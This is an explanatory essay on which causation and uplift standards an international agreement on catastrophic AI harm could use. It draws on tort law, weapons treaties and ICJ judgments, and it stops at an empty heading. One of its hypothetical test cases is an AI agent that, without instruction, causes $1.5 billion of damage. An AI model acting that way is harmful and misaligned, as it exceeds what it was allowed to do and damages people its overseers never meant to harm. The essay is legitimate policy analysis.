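# Causation and uplift standards for AI-enabled catastrophic harm

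## What a causation standard does in an agreement limited to AI catastrophes

A causation standard is the rule that a court, regulator or treaty body applies to decide whether one thing caused another. Homicide law needs one because nobody can be guilty of killing a person whose death they did not cause, and insurers need one to tell a loss by fire from a loss by flood. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would also need one, so that its members could distinguish disasters caused by an AI system from those in which AI was merely present, as telephones and cars are in most crimes.

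A causation standard is most needed in a catastrophe-only international agreement, which binds states only on AI risks or events of mass-harm scale. The argument for this narrow scope is sovereignty. A general AI treaty would cover hiring software, policing and election advertising, where governments have different policies and intend to keep them. A treaty limited to events that kill hundreds of people or cause billions of dollars in damage would leave those choices to each government. States would give up less, so more of them might sign, and those that did might accept stricter duties.

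That last hope deserves some doubt. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US-based experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts found most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. Mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards were among the least promising. These views date from early 2025 and concern American measures rather than a treaty, but binding rules did badly even though the panel was considering only catastrophes.

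A numerical threshold, such as a minimum number of deaths, and the verb that ties the AI system to the harm, such as "caused", "enabled" or "contributed to", keep such an agreement narrow. With a loose verb, the agreement would reach any large crime whose planners once consulted a chatbot, and states would lose the sovereignty that a narrow agreement lets them keep. But a strict verb can exclude serious harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined a 2023 policy in which the AI company Anthropic defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". She objected that this leaves out harm from several models that are each harmless alone but dangerous together, and harm that arises indirectly, such as from an AI arms race that ends in war. However, wording loose enough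 to cover indirect harms could also bring in others on her list, such as AI's extra energy use and the slow loss of trust in democratic institutions, which are the sort of subject a catastrophe-only agreement is meant to exclude.

### One verb, three jobs

Before any harm has happened, regulators would use the verb in the causation standard, such as "enable", to sort models. A model that could "enable" a mass killing would come under the agreement's duties on testing or security, unlike a translation app. After a disaster, an inspectorate would use the verb to decide whether the event falls under the agreement, and so whether members must report it or open their records. The same verb would later help decide whether a state broke its promise or a developer owes compensation.

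Antony Honoré draws this division in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). He distinguishes a forward-looking use of "cause", which yields recipes and predictions, from a backward-looking use that explains an event and an attributive use that determines how far an agent's responsibility extends. He says courts mostly explain and attribute. The members of a catastrophe-only agreement would rely at least as much on prediction, since they would much rather stop an attack than assign responsibility for one.

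Drafters need not use one verb for all three jobs, and when assigning responsibility they can drop the requirement that the responsible party caused the harm. An employer is liable for harm done by an employee, and the keeper of a dangerous dog is liable for its bite. Honoré explains in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that neither of them caused the harm, but they bear the risk of it. A developer or a state could likewise bear the risk of what an AI system does, though someone would still have to show that the AI system did the harm.

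### Three test events

Three invented events make it possible to compare one wording with another.

In the assisted attack, a group kills 200 people with the help of an AI model. Comparable groups succeed 2 times in 100 without the model and 5 times in 100 with it.

In the interchangeable-models case, the attack, death toll and success rates are the same, but two rival models on the market would have given the group the same help.

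In the unsupervised agent scenario, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) causes $1.5 billion of damage, though nobody instructed it to do harm.

The success rates are a convenience. In a real case nobody would know them exactly, and the parties would fight over them.

### The but-for test and its failures

The dominant test in Anglo-American tort and criminal law is the but-for test, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Michael Moore says the test appeals to people because, when they explain events or blame someone for them, they care whether the act made a difference.

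The unsupervised agent easily meets the standard, at least if investigators can trace the damage to it, because the damage would not have happened without it. The assisted attack is much harder to judge, and Moore's example of a tugboat shows why. A defendant destroys the boat's life preserver, and later a crewman falls overboard and drowns. A court has to guess whether anyone would have thought to use the life preserver, and whether they would have thrown it far enough and in time. For the assisted attack, it would have to guess whether the group, refused by the model, would have found a chemist, worked out the method from textbooks or given up.

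Asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act also requires deciding what to assume in its place. In the tugboat case, that might be an intact life preserver or one that the heavy seas had already smashed. For an AI model, it might be no AI at all, the previous year's model, or a competitor's.

The best-known failure of the but-for test occurs when several causes would each have been enough alone. Two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house. Because either fire would have burned it down by itself, neither caused the loss under the but-for test. Judges find that absurd and hold both people liable. In Honoré's version, two huntsmen independently shoot a third person at the same moment.

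A variation on the fire example is closer to the case of interchangeable models. Suppose the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. Lawyers treat only the first fire as the cause, yet the but-for test again finds that neither was. Without the first fire, the second would have destroyed the house minutes later, and the second made no difference because the house was already gone. The rival models are like the second fire, since they could have helped but didn't. If a developer can avoid responsibility by pointing to two competitors whose models would have given the same help, and each competitor could have done the same in its place, then no developer's model counts as a cause of 200 deaths that an AI model helped bring about.

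Hart and Honoré and the legal scholar Richard Wright repaired the test using John Stuart Mill's idea of a set of conditions that together suffice for a result. Under Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, even if another set would also have been enough. Each merging fire belongs to its own sufficient set, so each is a cause. The late fire belongs to none, because a sufficient set would have to include a house still standing when it arrived. For the interchangeable models, the set consists of the group's skill and materials, its target and the help it actually received. The other conditions were not enough without that help, so the model the group used is a cause and its rivals are not.

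The NESS test may be impossible to apply to an attack. To say that certain conditions "suffice", one needs reliable generalisations about what follows from what, and critics whom Honoré reports hold that these hardly exist outside inorganic physical processes. Such generalisations exist for fires but mostly not for human decisions, and an assisted attack involves dozens of those.

### Substantial factor, material contribution, uplift

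The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements, adopted a less logical solution. Under its substantial factor test, X caused Y if X played a significant part in bringing about Y, even if other causes were also at work. Both fire-setters therefore count as causes. Moore calls the test circular and vague, and thinks it handles the fires only because it leaves people free to follow their intuition. The first two Restatements also treated every but-for cause as automatically substantial, so the test only adds to the cases that the but-for test already covers.

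A treaty drafter who writes "substantial" may well want to exclude minor but-for causes. For example, a maps app that showed attackers an unguarded gate could be a but-for cause of 200 deaths, but few people would call it a substantial one. Without a definition, a tribunal could read the word as including or excluding such causes.

Material contribution, a standard that appears in statutes, is similar to the substantial factor test. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, uses the words "materially contribute". The phrase requires more than a trivial part in the harm but does not specify how much more. All three test events plausibly satisfy it. A fourth event, in which the model only saved the attackers a week of reading, might also satisfy it, though two honest judges could disagree.

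People who test AI models measure uplift and rarely discuss causes. Uplift is how much access to an AI system increases an actor's chance of causing harm, or the harm done. It is measured against a baseline, the situation without the AI system. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk of such harm from all sources.

In the assisted attack, the uplift is 3 successes per 100 attempts, or a factor of 2.5. For the interchangeable models, the uplift depends entirely on the baseline. It is also a factor of 2.5 compared with a world without AI, but zero compared with a world where the two rival models remain on sale. Both baselines are valid. The zero is accurate for a regulator with power over only one company, because withdrawing one of the three models would save nobody. The comparison with a world without AI is more informative for members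 of an agreement that binds all three developers' governments, since they could restrain the three models together.

Honoré doubted that one test of causation could serve every purpose. He wrote that the but-for test suits the idea that responsibility belongs to those who changed the course of events, NESS suits prediction, and a test of degree suits weighing many causes against each other.

### The attacker's own choice

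In both the assisted attack and the interchangeable-models example, people decided to kill. Lawyers call such a person an intervening actor because their choice comes between the developer's conduct and the harm. Under the common-law rule as Moore sets it out, a later human act breaks the causal chain if the person acted voluntarily and with great culpability, was sane and uncoerced, and did not get the motive from the defendant. Mass murderers usually meet these conditions, so a developer could be a but-for cause of the 200 deaths and still not be liable.

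In an example of Honoré's, someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, and a walker who has to go round by the canal falls in. The person who blocked the path is responsible. If a passer-by deliberately throws the walker in, most people blame the passer-by instead, although the blocked path raised the danger in both versions. But law also recognises responsibility for helping others, advising them or giving them the opportunity to do harm, and some theorists hold that the purpose of the broken rule determines how far liability extends. A rule written to stop AI models from assisting killers would be pointless if the killer's decision always excused the developer. An agreement should probably state that the killer's decision is not always an excuse, because the word "caused" alone leaves room for that defence.

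No such person exists in the case of the unsupervised agent. The agent itself cannot break the chain in law, since only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can bear legal responsibility. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that the chain back to people never breaks in today's machine learning. Somebody chose the training objective, somebody picked the data, and a third party may have configured the product and switched off a safeguard. Hilbert considers it enough that these decisions made the category of harm foreseeable, whether or not anyone foresaw the particular output. This is a persuasive argument that some person or company can be held responsible for the $1.5 billion, but it is less help in identifying which one. Hilbert lists the division of responsibility among data supplier, developer, deployer and user as an open gap, and falls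 back on joint liability where nobody can separate their contributions.

### Who must prove it, and how convincingly

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a point, and the party that bears it loses if the point isn't proved. The standard of proof is how convincing the proof must be. Prosecutors must prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers express as a probability above 50%.

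Small changes in either can reverse a result. Hilbert mentions the American scheme for people harmed by radiation, which pays if the exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused the illness. He also describes vaccine compensation, which presumes causation until somebody rebuts it, and where roughly 60% of awards come through settlements without any official finding that the vaccine caused the harm. His proposal for AI is more modest. When a system causes harm of a foreseeable kind, the law would presume a defect, and the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The company would bear this burden because it holds the records. The presumption starts only after someone has established that the system caused the harm, which is the disputed point in the assisted attack.

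The burden of proof can also shift before any harm occurs. Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle to the most capable systems, so that anyone who wants to deploy one must first show it is safe. Such a rule would affect which models the agreement covers, and regulators would not have to prove uplift for each model.

### From uplift to a probability of causation

Uplift describes groups of attackers, and a tribunal has one attack in front of it. The bridge between them is the probability of causation: the chance that a given harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause. Write p0 for the success rate without the model and p1 for the success rate with it. Imagine 100 groups that all use the model in the assisted attack. Five succeed. Two would have succeeded anyway, so the model accounts for the other three, and the chance that any one of the five successful attacks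 needed the model is three in five. In general,

probability of causation = (p1 − p0) / p1

which comes to 60% here. If the model raises success only from 2 in 100 to 2.8 in 100, the same sum gives 0.8 / 2.8, or 29%. Under the "more likely than not" standard, the claimant wins the first case and loses the second.

| Comparison | Successes per 100 without the model | Successes per 100 with it | Probability of causation | More likely than not? |
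|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted attack | 2 | 5 | 60% | Yes |
| Same attack, weaker model | 2 | 2.8 | 29% | No |
| Exact doubling | 2 | 4 | 50% | No, a tie |
| Interchangeable models, rivals still on sale | 5 | 5 | 0% | No |

The dividing line is a doubling of the baseline rate, and a claimant exactly on that line would lose under the ordinary civil standard but win under the radiation scheme. American courts have used the doubling rule for decades in cases about drugs and chemicals. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in the federal judges' manual on scientific evidence, reports that some courts require a doubling while others accept less when further evidence supports the claim. Mondaq's *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts* dates the manual's fourth edition to 31 December 2025. Tortini's *The 4th Reference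 Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a lawyer's blog post hostile to the new epidemiology chapter, found that much of it was carried over from the third edition.

A model may have a high probability of causation and still pose little danger. If a model raises an attack's success rate from 0.01% to 0.05%, there is an 80% chance that it caused any given success achieved with its help, but it adds only 4 successes per 10,000 attempts. For this reason, *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) distinguishes two quantities. After an event, lawyers want the probability of necessity, which is the 60% or 29% above. Policy makers looking ahead may care more about the probability of sufficiency, the chance that exposure would cause harm in a case that would otherwise have had none. For the assisted attack, that is 3 of the 98 groups that would have failed without help,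 or about 3%. Regulators deciding which models to cover and investigators deciding what caused an event would therefore use different figures from the same trial.

The formula assumes that the groups with and without the model are comparable, and that the model raises the risk by the same factor for everyone. The first assumption fails if determined, well-funded groups are the ones that seek out the model. They might have succeeded 4 times in 100 without it, in which case the model accounts for one success in five (20%), not three. A randomised trial makes its own groups comparable, but its result applies to the attackers only if they resemble the participants. Green and colleagues would not apply a risk figure from light smokers to heavy ones. They also quote a warning that a 1.5-fold average risk may consist of a fivefold risk for one person in ten and a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else.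 The formula then gives a probability of causation of 80% for the few and 9% for the rest, so evidence about who the attackers were could raise the probability above 50% in the weaker-model case or lower it below 50% in the stronger one.

The second assumption is that the model never thwarts an attack that would have succeeded. This can fail, because a model can give confident and wrong advice. Suppose that in every 100 groups it misleads one that would have managed alone. Then only one of the five successes would have happened anyway, and the probability of causation rises from 60% to 80%. With the weaker model it rises from 29% to 64%, so a claimant who would have lost now wins. Tian and Pearl prove that, for comparable groups, the formula without this assumption gives only a lower bound, and the upper bound is usually 100%. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) calls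 the assumption "often strong in practice" and adds that it no longer gives a single figure when the outcome is a matter of degree. Deaths and dollars are such outcomes. If the model turned an attack that would have killed 40 people into one that killed 200, the formula applies only after someone has chosen a threshold, say 100 deaths, and asked whether the attack would have crossed it without the model.

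The arithmetic is simpler for the unsupervised agent. If damage of this kind never happens without such an agent, p0 is zero and the probability of causation is 100%, however rare the event. Epidemiologists call diseases with only one cause signature diseases. Asbestosis is one, because by definition only asbestos causes it. Tortini warns that people easily overuse the idea. The judges' manual counts a rare vaginal cancer in young women as a signature of the drug DES, although doctors knew of the disease before pregnant women began taking the drug. Human hackers and ordinary software faults also cause billion-dollar losses, so the size of a loss alone can't show that an agent caused it, and investigators would need the agent's own logs.

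Statisticians have a deeper objection. On the strict view, a proportion across many cases is not a probability for any one of them. If 60% of the balls in a box are blue, each ball is still either blue or not, and in the same way the group that killed 200 people either needed the model or did not. Green and colleagues accept that using group figures to decide an individual case is outside epidemiology, and describe the doubling rule as the way courts adapt the evidence they have to the standard they must apply.

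The burden of proof therefore decides many cases. If nobody can establish how often the weaker model misleads attackers, the evidence is consistent with any figure from 29% to 100%. A claimant who must show more than 50% then fails. If the agreement instead requires the developer to show that the figure is 50% or less, the developer fails on the same facts.

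## Weapons treaties and state responsibility: how international law defines assistance

Negotiators of an AI agreement could borrow their causal wording from other treaties instead of from national courts. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid states to help others make these weapons, and neither sets a minimum amount of help. The International Court of Justice has had to decide how closely a government's misconduct must be connected to mass killing before the government owes compensation, and its answers vary with the situation.

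### Assistance "in any way"

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits members from transferring biological weapons, or the agents and equipment for them, "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". Members also must not in any way "assist, encourage, or induce" any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them.

A terrorist cell is a recipient, so the ban on transfers covers it, but it is not a state, a group of states or an international organisation, so the ban on assistance does not. This matters for AI because a chatbot that explains a production method transfers no germ, toxin or equipment. Read literally, Article III stops a government from sending the cell a culture but not from explaining how to grow one. The members have tried to close this gap by interpretation, reaffirming in a United Nations paper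 from the convention's seventh review conference that Article III covers any recipient at the "international, national or sub-national levels". But the word "recipient" comes from the ban on transfers, so a state could still dispute whether advice counts.

Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids member states to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits (text from PacLII, an online library of Pacific legal texts). Because it says "anyone", the ban covers help to non-state groups and individuals, such as a religious cult or a lone chemist.

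Neither convention sets an uplift threshold. The words "in any way" describe the form help may take, such as money, training, a manual or a phone call, and leave little room to argue about how much the help mattered. A government that trains a poisoner has assisted him even if he already knew most of what it taught him or another government would have trained him instead. A state accused of giving trivial help could still argue that it was not "assistance", and neither text contains a definition that would settle the question.

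The assistance clauses of the biological and chemical weapons conventions don't cover chemistry teachers or fertiliser exporters, because both conventions define what they ban by its purpose. The biological convention bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Under the chemical convention, a toxic chemical is not a weapon if it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity suit that use, so a company that sells chlorine to a waterworks is not assisting anything unlawful. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because the same answer about fermentation can help a vaccine plant or a weapons cell, and the developer usually can't tell which of them asked.

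It is less clear what the helper must know, because neither clause mentions knowledge. People normally encourage or induce others on purpose, so a lawyer could argue that "assist", listed alongside those verbs, also means deliberate help. On that reading, a state whose officials unknowingly supplied a poisoner would not be in breach. Without some such limit, a state would be in breach if its maps service showed chemical attackers an unguarded gate.

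The clauses bind states, but most AI developers are private companies, whose conduct is not automatically attributed to their governments. Both conventions deal with private people indirectly, by requiring each member to outlaw the same activities within its territory. If a company's chatbot helped a weapons cell, the company would answer to a national prosecutor. Its government would answer to other states only if the company had acted on its behalf or if the government had failed to legislate or enforce.

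### The risk test in the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates exports of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships, and has 118 parties according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* register. Banning all assistance would have ended this trade, so the treaty requires governments to assess each export before it leaves.

Under Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, a state must refuse an export licence if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, it must assess under Article 7 what the weapons could do. *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment* (2015), a chapter of an Oxford commentary on the treaty, lists the possibilities, including that the arms "could be used to commit or facilitate" a serious violation of the laws of war or human rights law, or an act of terrorism. The state then looks for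 measures that would reduce the risk, and must refuse the licence if an "overriding" risk remains.

Almost any rifle "could" facilitate a war crime, so the decision whether to export depends on the word "overriding", whose meaning the Oxford commentary describes as contentious. Some governments can take it to mean a risk that outweighs the sale's contribution to peace and security, and others a risk that is merely serious. The exporting state also makes the assessment, so the people most likely to suffer from a mistake have no part in it.

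Lawyers and campaigners also disagree about how certain a state must be that a crime will follow before Article 6 bars a transfer, and AI negotiators would probably have the same disagreement. An earlier United Nations conference draft barred only transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" genocide and similar crimes, which would have excused a dealer who armed a murderous regime purely for profit. The final text replaced purpose with knowledge. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigned for the treaty, reports that some lawyers take this to mean near certainty. They point to the rules on state complicity, whose drafters rejected a standard of what a state "ought to have known". The coalition answers that complicity rules deal with crimes already committed, whereas Article 6 is meant to prevent them. That is a good reason for a lower standard before a crime occurs, when wrongly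 refusing a transfer loses a sale but wrongly approving one may lead to deaths.

An AI agreement could copy the two stages of the Arms Trade Treaty. A government would forbid a developer to supply a model to a customer it knows to be planning a mass killing, and would assess the risk before allowing a general release. The government would not have to wait for an attack and then guess what the attackers would have done without the model. It would still need to decide whether the availability of rival models should affect its assessment. Article 7 of the treaty does not list the availability of similar weapons elsewhere as a consideration, so a state that defended an export by arguing that another country would have made the sale would be relying on a factor that is not in the text.

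### When one state helps another

When a treaty does not specify the consequences of a breach, lawyers turn to the general rules of state responsibility. The standard source for these rules is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. States can still set their own consequences for breaching an obligation, so an AI agreement could contain its own causal test, and the Commission's rules would apply only to matters the agreement left open.

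Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's internationally wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and would itself breach international law by committing it. Under the commentary, the help must actually have made the act easier, but it need not have been essential, and it is enough that it "contributed significantly". The Commission does not define how much help is significant, but it does describe assistance that was only an incidental factor and contributed to the injury to a minor degree or not at all.

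Responsibility for helping is narrower than responsibility for the harm. If the wrongful act could not have occurred without the help, the Commission attributes the injury to both states. If the act would clearly have happened anyway, the assisting state does not have to compensate for the injury, although its help was still wrongful. The but-for test therefore matters for compensation but not for deciding whether a state assisted.

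States may say little about whether assistance was necessary when they argue over responsibility for it. In 1986, American fighter planes attacked targets in Libya after taking off from British bases. Libya said that Britain was partly responsible because it had contributed "in a direct way", and Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. In the Commission's account, nobody asked whether the planes could have flown from somewhere else.

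Article 16 would still be of little use against AI assistance, mainly because of the intent requirement in its commentary. The article itself mentions only knowledge, but the commentary says that a state is responsible only if its officials intended their help to facilitate the wrongful act. It also says that a state giving aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it. A government that licensed a model for worldwide sale, knowing that some customer would eventually do harm with it, would not be responsible on either ground.

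The article also covers only help from one state to another, and the group in the assisted attack is private. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, has asked whether the rule extends to states that help organised armed groups, a question prompted by American work with local forces against Islamic State. Even help to another government can be hard to bring before a court, because an international court will not rule on the helper if it would first have to decide whether an absent state had acted unlawfully. If a government used a foreign model to kill people in a neighbouring country, the victims might be unable to sue the country that supplied the model unless the attacking government agreed to take part.

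### Two causal tests in the Bosnian Genocide case

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbia had supported those forces with money and supplies. Bosnia had already sued Serbia, and the International Court of Justice (2007) had to decide what responsibility a state bears for a massacre that it did not commit but might have prevented.

The judges used Article 16 as their guide to complicity. They decided that Serbia was not complicit, because nobody had conclusively shown that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men when they supplied their aid. The Genocide Convention's separate duty to prevent genocide demands much less of the claimant. It begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use whatever means it reasonably has, and the judges expect more of a state that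 has more capacity to influence the likely killers. Serbia had more influence than anyone and did nothing, so it had broken the duty.

A state is responsible for that breach if it manifestly failed to take measures within its power that "might have contributed" to preventing the genocide, so Bosnia did not need to show that Serbian action would have saved anyone. The judges also held that a state could not escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed, because such things are hard to prove and because several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not.

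That reasoning applies directly to the interchangeable models if each of the three developers is under a different government and each government uses the other two as an excuse. Under the 2007 test for breach, none of them could rely on the others' failures, because all three governments acting together might have prevented the attack.

To decide on compensation, the same judges asked whether there was a sufficiently direct and certain causal connection between Serbia's failure and the deaths. They said they could find one only if they could conclude, with a sufficient degree of certainty, that Serbia's compliance would in fact have averted the genocide. They could not conclude that, so they declared that Serbia had broken its duty but awarded no money. The two findings answer different questions, since a state can breach its duty to act even if acting would not have prevented the harm.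 Some scholars nonetheless found it contradictory to blame Serbia for not preventing the killings and then deny any causal link with them.

The judges gave no percentage for "a sufficient degree of certainty". In the assisted attack, the probability of causation is 60%, which would be enough in an ordinary civil case. Under the 2007 test, an injured state would probably not recover anything on that figure, especially as it would also have to prove that better supervision would have kept the group from getting the model. If supervision had an even chance of stopping the group's access, and that chance was independent of whether the group needed the model, the combined probability would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

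### Paying for injury "caused by" a breach

Under Article 31 of the Commission's articles, the general rule on compensation, a state must make full reparation for injury "caused by" its wrongful act. The Commission warns that factual causation is necessary but not sufficient, because the injury must also not be too remote. To test remoteness, courts have variously asked whether the damage was direct, whether it was foreseeable, whether officials caused it deliberately, and whether it was the kind of harm the broken rule was meant to prevent. The commentary quotes a contract lawyer's remark that no "single verbal formula" will solve the problem.

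The most useful of these tests for AI negotiators would be whether the rule was meant to prevent the harm. If treaty members promised to keep models from assisting mass killings and one of them neglected that promise, a mass killing would be such a harm, unlike a decline in the quality of chemistry homework.

The Commission also rejects a defence that often works in national courts, that a killer's free choice broke the chain of causation between a supplier and a death. In the Corfu Channel case, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Albania had not laid the mines, but it had failed to warn the ships, and Britain recovered its full claim. The Commission thinks full reparation should follow even more readily when the other cause is a private person, since there is then no second state to sue. It cites Iran, which became fully responsible for the detention of American embassy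 staff once it failed to protect them, although militant students had seized them on their own initiative.

When damage cannot be divided among those who caused it, a wrongdoer may be held liable for all of it. The Commission cites an old British claim against the United States over the crew of a ship, the *Zafiro*. The crew had done a substantial part of the damage, and unknown others had done the rest. The tribunal held the United States liable for all the damage because Britain could not be expected to identify which items the crew was responsible for. It disallowed interest, however, to account roughly for the damage others had done.

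The International Court of Justice returned to these questions in *Armed Activities* (2022), which decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for an unlawful war between 1998 and 2003. Dozens of armed groups and several armies had fought there at once. The Court kept the "sufficiently direct and certain" test, but added that the required causal connection may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury. It then treated two parts of Congo differently.

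Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, and an occupier has a duty to be vigilant against abuses by others, including rebels acting independently. Uganda therefore owed reparation for all damage from the conflict in Ituri, even damage done by third parties, unless it proved that its lack of vigilance had not caused a particular injury. Uganda cited the 2007 judgment in the Bosnian case and argued that Congo should have to prove that proper vigilance would have prevented the damage. The judges rejected the comparison because the Bosnian case had not involved an occupation. They also recalled that the court had meant the 2007 judgment to interpret only the Genocide Convention, not to set a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent.

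Outside Ituri, Congo had to prove its case. It received no compensation for the acts of rebels whom Uganda neither controlled nor had a duty to restrain. Uganda had supported the Congo Liberation Movement without controlling it, so the International Court of Justice decided to examine each kind of damage separately and ask whether that support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause. Uganda's role as a supplier without control is the closest in the case to that of an AI developer whose customers turn out to have killed people.

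For some of the damage, Congo also asked Uganda to pay 45%, a share meant to match the proportion of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The judges found no basis for this "in law or in fact". But they accepted that a state is not excused just because the damage had other causes, and that courts sometimes make one wrongdoer pay for everything and sometimes divide the responsibility. A market-share rule for AI, under which each of three developers' governments paid a third, would face the same objection unless the members wrote it into their agreement.

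Part of Congo's evidence resembled an uplift study. To show that the war had caused 180,000 civilian deaths, Congo relied on mortality surveys that estimate "excess" deaths by comparison with a baseline. It asked for about $4 billion for loss of life alone. According to *The International Court of Justice’s 2022 reparations judgment in DRC v. Uganda*, a case note, the court awarded $325 million for all damage combined, less than 3% of the total claim.

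The award was small partly because the judges loosened the rules of proof. They did not require Congo to name each victim, and they accepted reasonable estimates from United Nations investigations. They followed a commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which had used a lower standard of proof for the amount of damage and reduced its awards to allow for the uncertainty. The judgment reserves estimated lump sums for exceptional cases in which there is no doubt that the wrongful act caused an injury and only its size is unclear. It therefore does not support awarding 29% of the loss for the weaker model from the test events, because that model's 29% probability of causation reflects doubt about whether it caused the injury at all.

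In July 2025, the Court considered an even more dispersed kind of harm in its advisory opinion on climate change, a non-binding answer to questions from the United Nations General Assembly. It kept the "sufficiently direct and certain" test, which it said was flexible enough for the task. It separated whether climate change produced a given event or trend, which science can address, from how far a particular state is responsible for the damage, which judges must decide case by case. The Court said the causal link is more tenuous than with local pollution but not impossible to establish.

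Investigators of an AI disaster could divide their work the same way, first establishing whether a model helped and then whose failure allowed it to. The comparison with emissions works less well for the interchangeable models, because every country's emissions add to the same warming, while the two models the attackers did not use added nothing to the attack. The climate opinion is more helpful on breach, since it confirms that a state can be responsible for breaking its duty before anyone has proved damage. The International Law Commission gives the example of fishing in the closed season, which breaks a fisheries agreement whether or not anyone can show harm to the fish. An AI agreement could likewise treat an untested release as a breach and consider causation only when deciding compensation.

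### Proof when the other state holds the evidence

In disputes between states, as in national courts, the party alleging a fact must normally prove it. The standard of proof can rise with the gravity of the accusation. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice required fully conclusive evidence that Serbia had committed genocide or been complicit in it, and a high level of certainty that Serbia had failed to prevent it. The standard can also depend on the stage of the case. In *Armed Activities*, the Court required stronger proof to establish responsibility than to decide reparations.

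When the other side is better placed to establish the facts, judges relax the rule that the claimant must prove its case. The leading example is again Corfu Channel. Britain could not search Albania's files or question its coastguards to prove that Albania knew about the mines. The Court held that a state in this position should have "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no reasonable doubt. It concluded that nobody could have mined that stretch of water without Albania knowing.

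But the Court will not presume that a missing document would have supported the party that wanted it. In the Bosnian case, Serbia had produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the judges to demand the full versions, but they declined, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Many lawyers criticised that decision because the hidden passages might have shown what the government in Belgrade knew.

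In the unsupervised agent scenario, the damage might occur in one country while the agent's logs were stored on servers in another. Under Corfu Channel, the injured state could ask a tribunal to infer from the pattern of the attack and the control of the servers that the agent was responsible, but not to assume that deleted logs were incriminating. An agreement could provide for that assumption, and members that had promised to keep logs would have little reason to object.

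The Ituri rule would be more severe. It reverses the burden of proof because of a state's control and its duty of vigilance, and a government that licenses and inspects its AI developers has a weaker version of both. Judge Yusuf objected in *Separate opinion of Judge Yusuf* that the 2022 judgment required Uganda to prove a "double negative fact", that its failure had not caused each injury. The Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, notes in *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* that Congo may at least have had to provide initial evidence of the injury.

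Yusuf's objection is stronger for AI than for an occupation. Where the evidence cannot establish the probability of causation, a government that had to prove its failure made no difference would almost always lose. Members might accept this for a state that refused inspections and hid records, but they would be much less likely to accept it for one that had done its job imperfectly.

### What the AI texts say

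International statements on AI have mostly described what AI could do, so they have not had to explain a past event. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from a model's capability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This is narrower than the treaty clauses because it covers only meaningful assistance, and only to non-state actors. The ministers did not say what makes assistance meaningful or what it should be compared with.

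Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety had already proposed wording closer to uplift. Under their red lines, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability" of actors to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the two weapons conventions. An increase implies a baseline, but the scientists didn't name one. A separate red line forbids AI systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses. Because that line involves no human attacker, an investigator would need to connect only the system and the loss.

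The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which prominent scientists and politicians launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 but leaves the choice of limits to them. One example published with it is a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. On its own, "facilitate" is almost as broad as "assist in any way" and would cover a translation program or a good search engine.

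A full draft treaty of November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the figure that defines a frontier model in American laws. Inspectors would count chips and operations, and nobody would have to prove that a model had caused or assisted anything. The ban would therefore also cover a large model that had never helped an attacker. States that want an agreement limited to catastrophes, so that they can keep control of everything else, would give up much of that control.

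### Three wordings applied to the test events

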